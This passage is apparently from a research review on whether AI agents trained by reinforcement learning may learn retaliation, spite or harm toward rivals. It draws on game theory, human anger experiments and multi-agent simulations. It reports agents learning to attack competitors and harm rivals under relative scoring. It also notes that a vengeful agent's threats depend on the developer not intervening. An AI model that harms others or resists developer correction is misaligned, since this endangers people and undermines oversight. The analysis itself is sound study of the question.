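Dal Bó and Pujals (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, proved a more general result for patient players who rarely make mistakes. They asked which strategies can repel an invasion of a given size regardless of which other strategies invade. No unforgiving strategy can, including grim trigger, but win-stay, lose-shift can. It repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and switches after scoring 0 or 1. When one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to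 cooperation, so the punishment is brief.

Noise therefore selects for forgiveness, but only up to a point. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) simulated selection among simple strategies with at most two internal states, in a version of the game where players take turns. Some populations ended in a cooperative mixture dominated by a strategy that defects once after a defection and then tries to cooperate again. Others ended with everyone always defecting or everyone playing grim trigger. Cooperation was much less likely to emerge at higher error rates.

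Agents that deal with several partners at once can also mistakenly respond to one partner based on what another did. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, placed one player that always defects among 24 tit-for-tat players on a grid. When players made this mistake, defection spread until nobody cooperated. When the 24 players forgave a third of defections, the damage stayed mostly among the defector's neighbours. But forgiveness also raises a persistent defector's score, so a moderate amount worked best. An AI agent that carries its memory of one negotiation into the next might make the same mistake.

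### Punishment that never happens

If nobody ever makes a mistake, selection does not favor one cooperating strategy over another when they play each other. Always cooperating, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and grim trigger all earn exactly 3 points a round. So would a strategy that responded to a first defection by giving up everything it had to ruin the defector. These strategies differ only in how they respond to defection, which never occurs here. Dal Bó and Pujals recount an older proof that such ties are unavoidable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For every strategy, there is another that differs from it only after events that never occur when the two play each other.

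Because of such ties, Macé and colleagues are concerned that training may leave an agent with a bare urge to punish. A well-calibrated rule would have to account for what the offender gained, how likely others are to notice an offence, and how much of the game remains. An agent with an urge to harm defectors only has to identify them, so a learning process that favours simple solutions may settle on that urge.

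However, a lack of selection can also remove punishment altogether. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, populations of generous tit-for-tat players gradually turned into unconditional cooperators, since the ability to retaliate made almost no difference when nearly everyone cooperated. They compare this to birds that lose the ability to fly on islands without predators. Defectors then took over and the cycle began again. Ties in the score therefore don't predict excessive punishment unless something else favors it, such as a bias towards simple rules or tendencies that the agent had before training.

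Agents that end up cooperating may have learned harsh retaliation earlier in training, when defection was common and retaliating raised their scores. Once cooperation is established, their scores no longer create pressure to unlearn the retaliation.

How much pressure remains depends on how often players make mistakes. Reinforcement-learning agents usually choose some moves at random in order to explore, so training is rarely free of mistakes. Suppose grim-trigger players play games of 100 rounds and make a mistake in one move out of 10,000. About 2% of games then contain a mistake, which on average comes halfway through and reduces each player's score by 2 points a round for the remaining 50 rounds. The average loss across all games is about 2 points out of 300, which could easily be hidden by the ordinary variation in training scores. If players make a mistake in one move out of 100, 87%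 of games contain at least one, and the disadvantage of never forgiving is easy to see.

### Scoring agents against each other

In the cases so far, agents have succeeded by earning points for themselves. If selection instead compares each agent's score with its rivals' scores, it can favour harm unrelated to deterrence.

Suppose each of N agents receives its own points minus the average of the others' points. An agent can give up 1 point to make one rival lose 3. Its own points fall by 1, but the average of the others falls by 3/(N − 1), so its score changes by

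−1 + 3/(N − 1).

Harming one rival raises an agent's score by 2 when there are two agents and by 0.5 when there are three. The score doesn't change with four agents and falls by 0.25 with five, so the harm helps the agent only in groups of fewer than four. If a single move takes 3 points from every rival, the rivals' average falls by 3 and the move helps in a group of any size. In a tournament that keeps only the top scorer, harming the leader can also help in a group of any size.

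Small populations produce the same incentive even if nobody designs the scoring that way. A new strategy spreads if it earns more than the others' average, which it can do by lowering their earnings. Harming a few individuals lowers that average in a small population but not in an infinite one. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) showed that players in a stable finite population act both to raise their own payoffs and to reduce their competitors', and that the second motive is stronger in smaller populations.

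The strength of selection for harming opponents depends on how many of the compared agents the harm reaches. Ireland (2006) shows in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* that when N players are divided into separate games of n players each, the weight on harming opponents is (n − 1)/(N − 1). In the earlier market example, two self-interested sellers each sold 3.33 units and earned 11.1. If selection compares only those two, the weight is 1, so each ends up selling 5 units, the price falls to zero, and both earn nothing. Adding a second, separate market with two more sellers reduces the weight to 1/3, and each seller then sells 3.75 units and earns 9.4. With many such markets, the outcome approaches ordinary self-interest.

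In *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, Chalub and Souza (2025) give an example in which two animals compete for something worth 3 units, and a fight takes 10 units from the loser. Aggressive "hawks" do badly against each other, but a hawk never ends up with less than its opponent. A single hawk was more likely than chance to take over in populations of up to about 13, and less likely than chance in larger ones.

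*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which spite can evolve even in a large population, although the standard model rules it out. Selection in their model depends on who does better in each pairwise encounter, instead of on average payoff across the population. A training scheme that copied the winner of every match and discarded the loser would resemble this model.

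None of this harm is retaliation, and it may not be spite either. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that animals that harm others indiscriminately in small populations are selfish, because they benefit from the harm. An agent trained on relative scores may likewise harm its rivals only to win. We can't tell from the scoring arithmetic whether it also comes to value their losses in themselves.

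Relative scoring also removes the reason for cooperating. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma where each player's score is their own points minus the other's, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments on total points across many opponents, but it can never finish ahead of its partner, because it never defects more often than its partner does.

### Comparing attempts is different from comparing players

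Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method for training language models. Its name suggests it might create this kind of rivalry. For each task, the model produces a group of separate attempts, called rollouts. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

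The comparison is normally between attempts by one policy, not between the players in a game. For example, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) applies GRPO to hidden-role games. Each group contains the same model's continuations from the same or a comparable position, and the group average excludes rival players' scores.

Suppose the model plays a game four times. In three attempts it leaves its rival alone and earns 5 points. In the fourth it gives up 1 point to make the rival lose 3, and earns 4. The average is 4.75, so the peaceful attempts score 0.25 above it and the harmful one 0.75 below. Training therefore makes the harmful move less likely, regardless of how much the rival loses. When an attempt can't affect the rewards of the others, subtracting their average reduces random variation without changing what training favours.

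That protection depends on the attempts being independent. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on the rest of the group, such as a bonus for giving an answer unlike the others. It proves that GRPO then counts an attempt's effect on the other attempts' rewards with a weight of −1/(K − 1), where K is the size of the group. This is Schaffer's relative-payoff game, with the group as the population. An attempt that gave up 1 point to make another lose 3 would come out ahead in groups of fewer than four, as before. The paper also reports training a nine-billion-parameter model, which settled very close to the predicted mixture of answers in all 12 runs that had an exact prediction. These experiments concerned the diversity of answers, not agents harming each other.

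A developer could still create the same incentive by putting the players of a single game into one comparison group, so that each player's reward counts against the others'. GRPO also won't remove rivalry that is already in the reward. If a model earns points for finishing ahead of its opponent, attempts that hurt the opponent may score above average, and training will reinforce them.

The table combines these results with those for one-off encounters. It assumes that training rewards agents for their total score over a whole game or series of games. "Visible" means that other agents can recognise the disposition before they choose.

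| Encounters | Mistakes | Score | Disposition | What theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | Any rate | Own points | Hidden | Punishment that lowers the punisher's score disappears |
| One-off | Rare | Own points | Visible | Strong vengefulness can persist, with little to keep it moderate |
| One-off | Frequent | Own points | Visible | Vengefulness lowers the avenger's score too often to survive |
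| Repeated | None | Own points | Either | Retaliation can sustain cooperation if δ is high enough, but its severity is arbitrary and it may fade from disuse |
| Repeated | Occasional | Own points | Either | Retaliation that forgives does best among patient agents |
| Repeated | Frequent | Own points | Either | Cooperation often fails, and agents may settle on constant defection or grim trigger |
| Either | Any rate | Relative to a few rivals | Either | Agents harm rivals whether or not the rivals have wronged them |
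| Either | Any rate | Relative to the average of many rivals | Either | Close to the results for own points, unless one move can harm most rivals at once |

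## Experiments on anger and punishment in people

Human anger is the only known case in which selection for success in bargaining may have produced a real motive to retaliate. Experiments on people are therefore the closest available test of the theory. They can also show whether the motive that emerged is a good calculation of when punishment benefits the punisher or something cruder.

### Anger as a bargaining tool

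In their recalibrational theory of anger, the psychologists Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides propose that people give others' welfare a certain weight relative to their own when they make decisions. They call this weight the welfare tradeoff ratio. Someone whose ratio towards you is 1/2 will harm you for their own benefit only if they gain at least half as much as you lose. They would take 3 units if it made you lose 4, but they would not take 1 unit for the same loss to you.

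Under this theory, people get angry when someone's behaviour reveals a lower ratio than they feel entitled to, and anger serves to raise it. An angry person can threaten to harm the other person or to withhold benefits. Threatening to withhold benefits suits friends and colleagues, who have cooperation to withdraw.

*Anger*, a web page by the researchers' own group, the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, gives the example of someone who ruins your silk scarf. Suppose you lose 4 units and the culprit gained 1 unit by using the scarf to wipe off ketchup. Their ratio towards you can't be above 1/4, so if you expected 1/2, you get angry. But if they used it as a tourniquet to save a child, they might have done the same even if they cared about you a great deal, so you have little reason for anger even though the scarf is just as ruined.

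### Strength and temper

If people use anger to bargain, those with more bargaining power should get angry more easily. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides tested eleven such predictions on American students in *Formidability and the logic of human anger* (2009). They measured strength by weightlifting, grip, flexed biceps, and ratings by the students themselves and by others. According to *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*, stronger men were more prone to anger, had fought more, felt more entitled and reported more success in conflicts. Among women, attractiveness was associated with the same traits except fighting, but strength was not.

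*The Importance of Physical Strength to Human Males* (Sell, Hone and Pound, 2012) used the 2009 data to compare upper-body strength, which matters most in a fight, with leg strength. In a regression predicting anger from both, the standardised coefficient was 0.33 for the chest press and 0.02 for the leg press. The difference fits the theory, but the chest-press coefficient was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

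Strong men could also have learned from experience that losing their temper works. Sell acknowledged this in UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes*, but pointed to a finding that such learning doesn't easily explain. Stronger men also favoured military force more, even though their own strength has no bearing on how well an army fights. The researchers think the mind still follows a rule from a time when people lived in small groups and one man's strength could decide a conflict. Another possibility is that men who admire force spend more time building muscle. Sell told Pacific Standard's *Putin's Pecs* that the link between strength and anger held after controlling for time spent on weight training, and that his team had also found it among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who have no gyms. These results answer the objection for anger, but they don't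 address it for opinions about war.

Attempts to repeat the result elsewhere have had mixed success. Sell, Hone and Pound list supporting studies from India, the Central African Republic and Bolivia. Price, Dunn and colleagues, in *Anthropometric Correlates of Human Anger*, scanned the bodies of 118 people at an English university and found few of the effects in the full sample. Most appeared only after they dropped the 27 participants older than 23, which left 40 men. Among these men, the more muscular were more prone to anger but had not fought significantly more. The age cut made the sample resemble the original ones, but the researchers made it after seeing the full results, so the findings are weaker support than if they had planned the cut in advance.

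### What makes people angry

The theory makes more precise predictions about what triggers anger, and these have held up better. *The grammar of anger* (Sell, Sznycer and colleagues, 2017) reports 23 experiments in the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania and India, and among the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

In one story, a classmate pushes ahead of you at a payphone and you miss your bus. The classmate needed the call to avoid losing a winning lottery ticket. The two versions of the story differed only in whether the ticket was worth $1,000 or $5. In all five industrialised countries studied, people's anger dropped more, or rose less, when the ticket was worth $1,000. The effect ranged from 0.39 standard deviations in Romania to 1.15 in the United States. This counts against the idea that people get angry at inequality as such, since the larger prize leaves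 the offender further ahead.

The Shuar heard a different story, about a borrowed chainsaw or cooking pot. The women responded as predicted, but the men showed no significant difference between versions. The researchers suggest they had misjudged the stakes by treating firewood as a small benefit, though the Shuar cook on wood fires. They didn't interview the men afterwards to check.

Other experiments varied whether a prankster who hid a slug in someone's lunch knew whose lunch it was. People were angrier when the prankster knew the lunch was theirs. When participants imagined calming a friend they had angered, they preferred to argue that the harm was small, that they had gained a lot from it, or that they hadn't known whom they were harming. Each argument implies a higher regard for the victim.

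Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, independently repeated the studies with 225 people in Brazil. They found effects of 0.55 standard deviations for the lottery ticket and 1.37 for the targeted prank. So the pattern is reliable, at least in what people say about imagined events. But participants only read stories, so they were not actually cheated and could not retaliate. Their answers also fit a simpler account in which people excuse harm done for a good reason. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about what triggers anger than about whether it evolved for bargaining.

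### Paying to punish strangers

Economists have studied punishment in experiments with real money. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) put 240 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 units and could keep them or put them into a common project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 units to each member, so for each unit contributed, the contributor lost 0.6 and the group gained 0.6 overall. Each student would end up with 32 units if everyone contributed everything, compared with 20 if everyone kept everything.

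After seeing the contributions, students could give up 1 unit to take 3 away from another group member. Fehr and Gächter hid the students' identities and reshuffled the groups after every round so that no two students met twice. This is close to the stranger test described earlier. Even so, 84% of the students punished at least once. About three quarters of the punishments came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. Contributions fell when punishment wasn't allowed, and by the last round 59% of students contributed nothing. When students could punish, 78% contributed at least 15 of their 20 units in the last round.

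Anger seems to drive much of this punishment. Fehr and Gächter asked students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 units when the others had contributed about 16, and 47% rated their anger 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. *Group membership and adolescents' third-party punishment* cites more direct evidence that observers punished more harshly after researchers induced anger and less harshly after researchers inhibited it.

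People sometimes punish cooperators too. In *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter report on a similar game, played in fixed groups for ten rounds in 16 cities. Some participants punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston and Copenhagen, but in Athens and Muscat people punished generous members about as heavily as free riders, and the option to punish did little to increase cooperation. Revenge is one likely explanation, since people who had lost units for contributing little could guess that the high contributors were responsible and retaliate.

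Even well-aimed punishment may not benefit the punisher. In *Winners don't punish*, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2008) had 104 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a third move, in which a player gave up 1 unit to make the other lose 4. The extra move increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the students who used it most often earned the least. The top earners mostly answered defection with defection, as in tit-for-tat. Bad luck may explain some of this correlation, since meeting more defectors would both lower a player's earnings and give them more reason to punish. Still, training an agent to maximise its own points would probably favour withdrawing cooperation over giving up points to harm the other player when both options are available.

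That conclusion depends on how long the game lasts. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) compared groups that played 10 rounds with groups that played 50. In the long game, groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't, because once members had learned to contribute, they seldom needed to punish.

The philosopher Francesco Guala objected in 2012 that we may learn little from these games about life outside the laboratory. He found hardly any evidence that people in small societies punish cheats at a serious loss to themselves. Instead, they gossip about cheats, ridicule them and shun them. If so, the experiments show that people will punish when an experimenter gives them a convenient way to do it, but not that our ancestors often punished alone at a loss to themselves.

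### Does showing anger work?

Anger helps in bargaining only if other people give way to it, and they often do. Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead (2004) had students negotiate the sale of mobile phones by computer against a scripted opponent they believed was a person. The students conceded more when the opponent's messages expressed anger than when they expressed happiness or no emotion. Anger had this effect even though it was conveyed only in text, without a face or voice.

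Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker (2014) tested whether an angry face makes a threat more believable. Proposers in an ultimatum game saw a short film of the responder along with a written demand. An angry face increased offers when the responder demanded 70% of the money, but made no difference when the responder demanded half. A threat to reject less than half is believable anyway, so the angry face only made the larger demand more credible.

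Anger can also backfire. Marwan Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens (2006) found that expressing anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives to a deal. Stéphane Côté, Ivana Hideg and van Kleef (2013) found that negotiators who faked anger faced higher demands, because the other side trusted them less. When negotiators made themselves feel angry before showing it, the other side demanded less. This is some of the best evidence that people can partly tell real anger from fake, as the commitment theory requires.

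A bargainer can also commit without any emotion. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students play an ultimatum game over 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a minimum, which the computer then enforced. A self-interested responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer would get 2 either way, but nobody did. Most responders asked for about half, although proposers in the ordinary game claimed much more than half.

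The power to commit still helped responders, who earned about 1.24 euros more on average than in the ordinary game. When both sides could commit, they converged on an equal split, and by the end nearly every pair agreed rather than deadlocking as earlier calculations suggested. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this restraint to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities. An agent trained only to maximise its own earnings would have no such concern, so the good outcome may not carry over to it.

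### Revenge and deterrence

Someone who punishes purely to deter should punish harder when offenders are more likely to escape. If a theft brings in 100 units and the thief gets caught half the time, the fine must exceed 200 to make stealing unprofitable on average. If only one thief in ten gets caught, it must exceed 1,000.

People don't seem to reason this way. In *Why do we punish?*, Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson (2002) asked 336 participants to sentence offenders in written cases. Sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence but hardly changed with how likely it was to be detected or how common it was. In another study, 351 participants said they supported deterrence, yet still sentenced according to what the offender deserved. Participants were judging strangers' crimes, so the results are only indirect evidence about victims' revenge.

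Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Fehr (2014) came closer to testing revenge. They let participants reduce an unfair player's earnings without the player ever learning of it. Hidden punishment can't teach anyone a lesson, but victims and uninvolved observers both often used it, as we would expect if people had a retaliatory disposition.

Jackson, Choi and Gelfand nevertheless argue in their 2019 review that revenge may have evolved as a deterrent. These results are compatible with that view, because a motive can deter on average even if the person who has it doesn't work out whether deterrence is possible on a given occasion.

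People's anger also responds to the size of the harm, what the offender gained and whether the offender meant it. Sell and colleagues note that an apology usually ends the anger, even without compensation. Experiments by Christopher Anderson and Louis Putterman (2006) showed that people punish less as punishing becomes more expensive. But people neglect the chance of detection and whether the offender will ever find out about the punishment. One possible reason is that our ancestors mostly dealt with known offenders face to face, so selection had little opportunity to make people sensitive to these factors. Training could similarly leave an agent insensitive to any factor that affects whether punishment is worthwhile but never varies in its environment.

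### From people to trained agents

Human anger comes with signals that are hard to fake. According to Sell, Hone and Pound, observers in four cultures could judge men's strength quickly and accurately from the body, face or voice. Sell and colleagues add that the angry face exaggerates signs of strength. A software agent has no body to signal strength with, but it could give others a record of its past games and, unlike a person, access to its own program.

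People also keep one identity for life and, for most of human history, lived in small groups where others remembered what they had done. An agent's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can run in thousands of copies under different names. A reputation for retaliation is worth little to the copies if other agents can't link them, but may be worth far more than it is to a person if they can. For example, if one copy gives up 1 unit to punish a cheat, and news of this saves each of 1,000 copies 0.01 units in later dealings, the copies together gain 10 units for the 1 they lost. Training that credits each copy only with its own score would not count the benefit to the other copies.

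Anger also commits people to retaliating because they can't switch it off at will. A developer can retrain an AI agent or replace its goals, so an opponent facing a vengeful agent might refuse to give in and appeal to the developer. The agent's threat is credible only if the developer can't or won't intervene.

Selection in people also acted over many generations, while a training run may last days or weeks. But a run can include a vast number of encounters, and Sell's caveat about learning from payoffs suggests that a readiness to anger might not need generations of selection. A language model may need neither generations of selection nor learning from payoffs, since it can learn the human pattern from text, including people's indifference to whether punishment deters.

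## Simulations: small learning agents that punish and sanction

Small agents trained from scratch have neither the inherited tendency to anger that people bring to these games nor what language models learned from human text. If such an agent punishes, either its rewards taught it to or its designer built the tendency in, and the description of its training usually shows which.

### Why simple learners end up defecting

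Many of these agents use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every move, it adjusts its estimate for that move towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of its best next action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. Such an agent is called a naive learner if it treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment, even though they are learning too.

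In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) found that all their Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. The Q-learners had more difficulty playing each other, because each agent's partner kept changing its behavior as it learned. Agents that remembered more past moves and explored for longer did best. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) cites this work among several studies in which pairs of learners often ended in mutual defection.

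Reciprocity is hard to discover because it benefits an agent only once another agent reciprocates. Against a partner that ignores the agent's moves, defecting always scores higher, so two agents that begin at random soon learn to defect. After that, an agent that tries cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 1. If each agent picks its move by a coin toss in 5% of rounds and defects in the rest, both will cooperate in the same round about once in 1,600 rounds. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes this as a trap in which occasional experiments only confirm that defecting is best. Agents sometimes escape, but a long period of disorganised play can then lower their payoff estimates so far that they return to defecting.

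How responsive does a partner have to be before cooperating pays? Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give an exact answer for a game in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. Let x be how often the agent cooperates, q the partner's chance of cooperating after a defection, and r how much higher that chance is after cooperation. The partner then cooperates in a share q + rx of rounds, and the agent's average payoff is

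b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

Cooperating more often raises an agent's payoff only if r is greater than c/b. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, the partner's probability of cooperating must be more than 50 percentage points higher after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Only one in eight randomly chosen partner strategies meets this condition.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that started with random strategies and repeatedly adjusted them in whichever direction most improved their own payoff against the whole population. At first, the agents forgave less and less, until they cooperated after only 0.1% of defections. When all the agents learned at the same rate, they went on to defect all the time. When their learning rates varied, the slower learners still reciprocated cooperation after forgiveness had collapsed, and the population moved to tit-for-tat and then to a generous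 version that forgives about half of all defections. Agents taken out of training during the unforgiving phase would have been extremely harsh, although further training on the same rewards would have made them lenient.

### Which kinds of retaliation reward can hold in place

Another problem with tit-for-tat is that it can require an agent that learns from reward to retaliate when forgiving would earn it more. If a tit-for-tat partner defects once and the agent retaliates, the two will take turns defecting, and the agent will get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If the agent forgives the defection, both will cooperate and it will get 3 every round. When the discount factor δ is 0.8, retaliating is worth 13.9 points and forgiving is worth 15. Forgiving is better whenever δ is above 2/3, but tit-for-tat deters defection only when δ is at least 2/3. So when agents are patient enough for tit-for-tat to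 sustain cooperation, a victim that cares only about its score has no reason to retaliate, and would need a habit or motive that its reward doesn't supply.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) lists only three rules that can be stable when a Q-learner that remembers one round plays a copy of itself. These are always defecting, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Under grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, the two cooperative rules, the victim of a defection gains by punishing. With win-stay, lose-shift, for example, a victim that cooperates in what would have been the single round of mutual defection gets 0 rather than 1 and delays the return to cooperation.

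Whether this brief punishment deters defection depends on the payoffs. With the usual payoffs, a defector gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in the next round, so even a slight preference for earlier points makes defection worthwhile. Win-stay, lose-shift would deter defection whenever δ was above 1/2 if defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. The two players share one table of value estimates, which start out too optimistic. Defecting keeps yielding less than its estimate, so the table eventually favours cooperating after mutual defection. Sharing the table makes both players switch at once, so neither is exploited. They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls far enough for cooperation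 to last. The agents learned this strategy, which punishes defection, from reward alone, but they needed a favourable starting point and a partner that always switched at the same time.

Partners that already reciprocate also make retaliation easier to learn. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, trained Q-learners against a pool of established strategies in 20-round games, rewarding them both for their own points and for finishing ahead. The rule they learned usually retaliates by copying the opponent's last move, as tit-for-tat does. Yet even with the reward for beating the opponent, it forgives a defection in the opening round and tries cooperating again after two rounds of mutual defection.

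### Fighting over apples

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only way to harm a partner is to stop cooperating. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began giving agents a separate way to attack each other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) placed two agents on a grid and gave them 1 point for each apple they collected. The agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other player for a while. Hitting a rival earned no points, so an agent could benefit only by having the apples to itself while the rival was gone.

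After 40 million steps of training, agents used the beam more where apples grew back slowly and where a hit removed the rival for longer. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, since the benefit of removing a rival arrives later. Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. But in a second game, where two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, larger networks made agents more cooperative, because hunting together was the harder skill.

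Pairs of aggressive agents typically took turns knocking each other out, which gave each some time alone with the apples. Competition is therefore enough to explain the pattern, even though it looks a lot like a feud. The agents chose their actions from the current view of the map and kept no record of earlier frames, so they were poorly equipped to hold grudges.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, made the apples a shared resource that agents could destroy. Apples grew back faster when others were left nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovered during that game. A hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps. The agents soon learned not to use the beam, since food was plentiful and aiming wasted time. After about 900 games, they picked so efficiently that they stripped the map each time. From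 about the 1,500th game, they learned that removing others left more apples for themselves, and gradually began attacking even when apples were less scarce. The harvest recovered as the fighting spread, because fewer agents were picking at any moment.

In another version, only one of the twelve agents could fire a beam. It learned to guard a small territory, kept the others out, harvested sustainably and collected more apples than they did. It may have just removed any agent that came near its apples, which is a simpler explanation than that it was punishing overharvesting. The others had no beam, so it could not have been retaliating for being shot.

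Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often agents fired, and Perolat and colleagues measured peace by how much time agents spent in play. Neither measure distinguishes attacking a rival that has just attacked from attacking one that is merely close to the food. To detect retaliation, an experimenter could place two equally threatening rivals beside the same apples, let only one of them attack first, and see which one the agent shoots. To tell the rivals apart, the agent would need some memory, or at least a visible mark on the attacker.

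### Sanctions that designers supply

Punishing an agent for taking too much is harder to learn than driving away a competitor. The punisher loses something immediately but benefits only after the offender changes its behaviour, which may take many games, and other agents share the benefit. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary learners in several games with punishment added to their possible actions. In one game, an agent earned 1 point for any coin it picked up, but its partner lost 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. The independent learners never found an effective way to punish and kept taking each other's coins.

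Researchers have therefore usually given agents some help. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier methods for direct punishment, including one by Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), depend on additions such as a reputation system or on the assumption that punishing can itself bring a benefit. Köster and colleagues (2022) used a hand-written classifier to mark which behaviour counted as an offence, and found that this could help agents learn to enforce and obey rules.

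Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let agents learn what counts as an offence. Each agent could see every punishment in the group and learned to predict which behaviour the others would punish. Chance patterns of punishment early in training then grew, because each punishment encouraged other agents to punish the same thing. In two games, this reduced free-riding and raised the agents' rewards, although a group could also settle on a less useful norm. The agents learned whom to punish, but the designers had built in the motivation to punish whatever the group disapproved of. This motivation also differs from a grudge, because an agent joins in whether or not the offender has harmed it.

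A built-in motive like this can keep agents from learning the task. When Tang and colleagues put two agents of a similar design into the coin game, both ended up punishing every action, collecting the internal reward for punishing, and neither learned to pick up coins.

Tang and colleagues' own method also builds in the punishment but limits it. Each agent first learns which of its partner's actions would hurt it most and treats those as defections. It then follows a fixed formula, punishing worse defections more heavily and punishing less often if earlier punishments haven't reduced the partner's defections.

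Their analysis of a group game shows how this produces cooperation. Five agents can each contribute 1 unit, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets 0.6 of its own unit back and so loses 0.4. If the other four agents each fine a non-contributor more than 0.1, it loses more than 0.4 in total, so contributing is better. In simulations, the agents cooperated fully with fines of 0.3 or more, even when the punisher lost up to 1.4 units by imposing a fine.

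The punisher's own loss doesn't appear in that condition. An agent takes the same loss from punishing others whether or not it contributes itself, so the loss cancels out. In this analysis, the agent learns only whether to contribute. Because the formula determines whether it punishes, it can't learn to punish less, even when punishing causes it a very large loss.

Other designers write the motive directly into the reward. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) describes one type of agent that received a reward of 5 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and another type that received the same reward for any defection. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) describes an imitating agent that received an added reward based on how sociable its partner seemed to be, and that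 learned to respond much as tit-for-tat does. Hostile or retaliatory behaviour in such agents is not evidence that ordinary game rewards would have produced it.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent that comes closer to having a temper. It can't see its partner's rewards, so it estimates them as if it were in the partner's position. It simultaneously learns a cooperative policy that maximises its own expected reward plus a multiple of the partner's, and a hostile policy that maximises its own minus a multiple of the partner's. The hostile objective has the same form as the spiteful seller's, which subtracted a third of a rival's earnings.

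The agent normally cooperates, but it keeps a running total of how much worse its partner's moves have been than those expected from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. This is a mild form of vengefulness by the behavioural definition used earlier, because the agent values its partner's loss as an end while it is hostile. The designers chose the motive, trigger and duration, and the agent learned how to act on them.

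The method worked well in the prisoner's dilemma. Morri and colleagues paired their agent with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Two PPO agents playing each other had settled on mutual defection, with a combined score of 2 points a round. When Morri's agent could only cooperate, the PPO agent exploited it, earning 3.7 points to Morri's agent's 0.7. When Morri's agent could also switch to the hostile policy, the pair earned a combined 5.99 points a round out of a possible 6.

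Switching worked less well in a game where agents had to clean a river to make apples grow, and could "zap" each other out of play for five rounds. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for an agent limited to the cooperative policy. Its PPO partner cleaned somewhat more, but the pair's average score was 16, versus 18 when the agent only cooperated and 14 for two PPO agents. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Still, knocking out a partner also stops it from cleaning, so hostility was less useful here than in the prisoner's dilemma.

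### Algorithms that learn price wars

Pricing algorithms are the clearest case of agents learning to retaliate without being designed to. They are also widely used. Bertrand and colleagues report that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers were using automated pricing by 2015.

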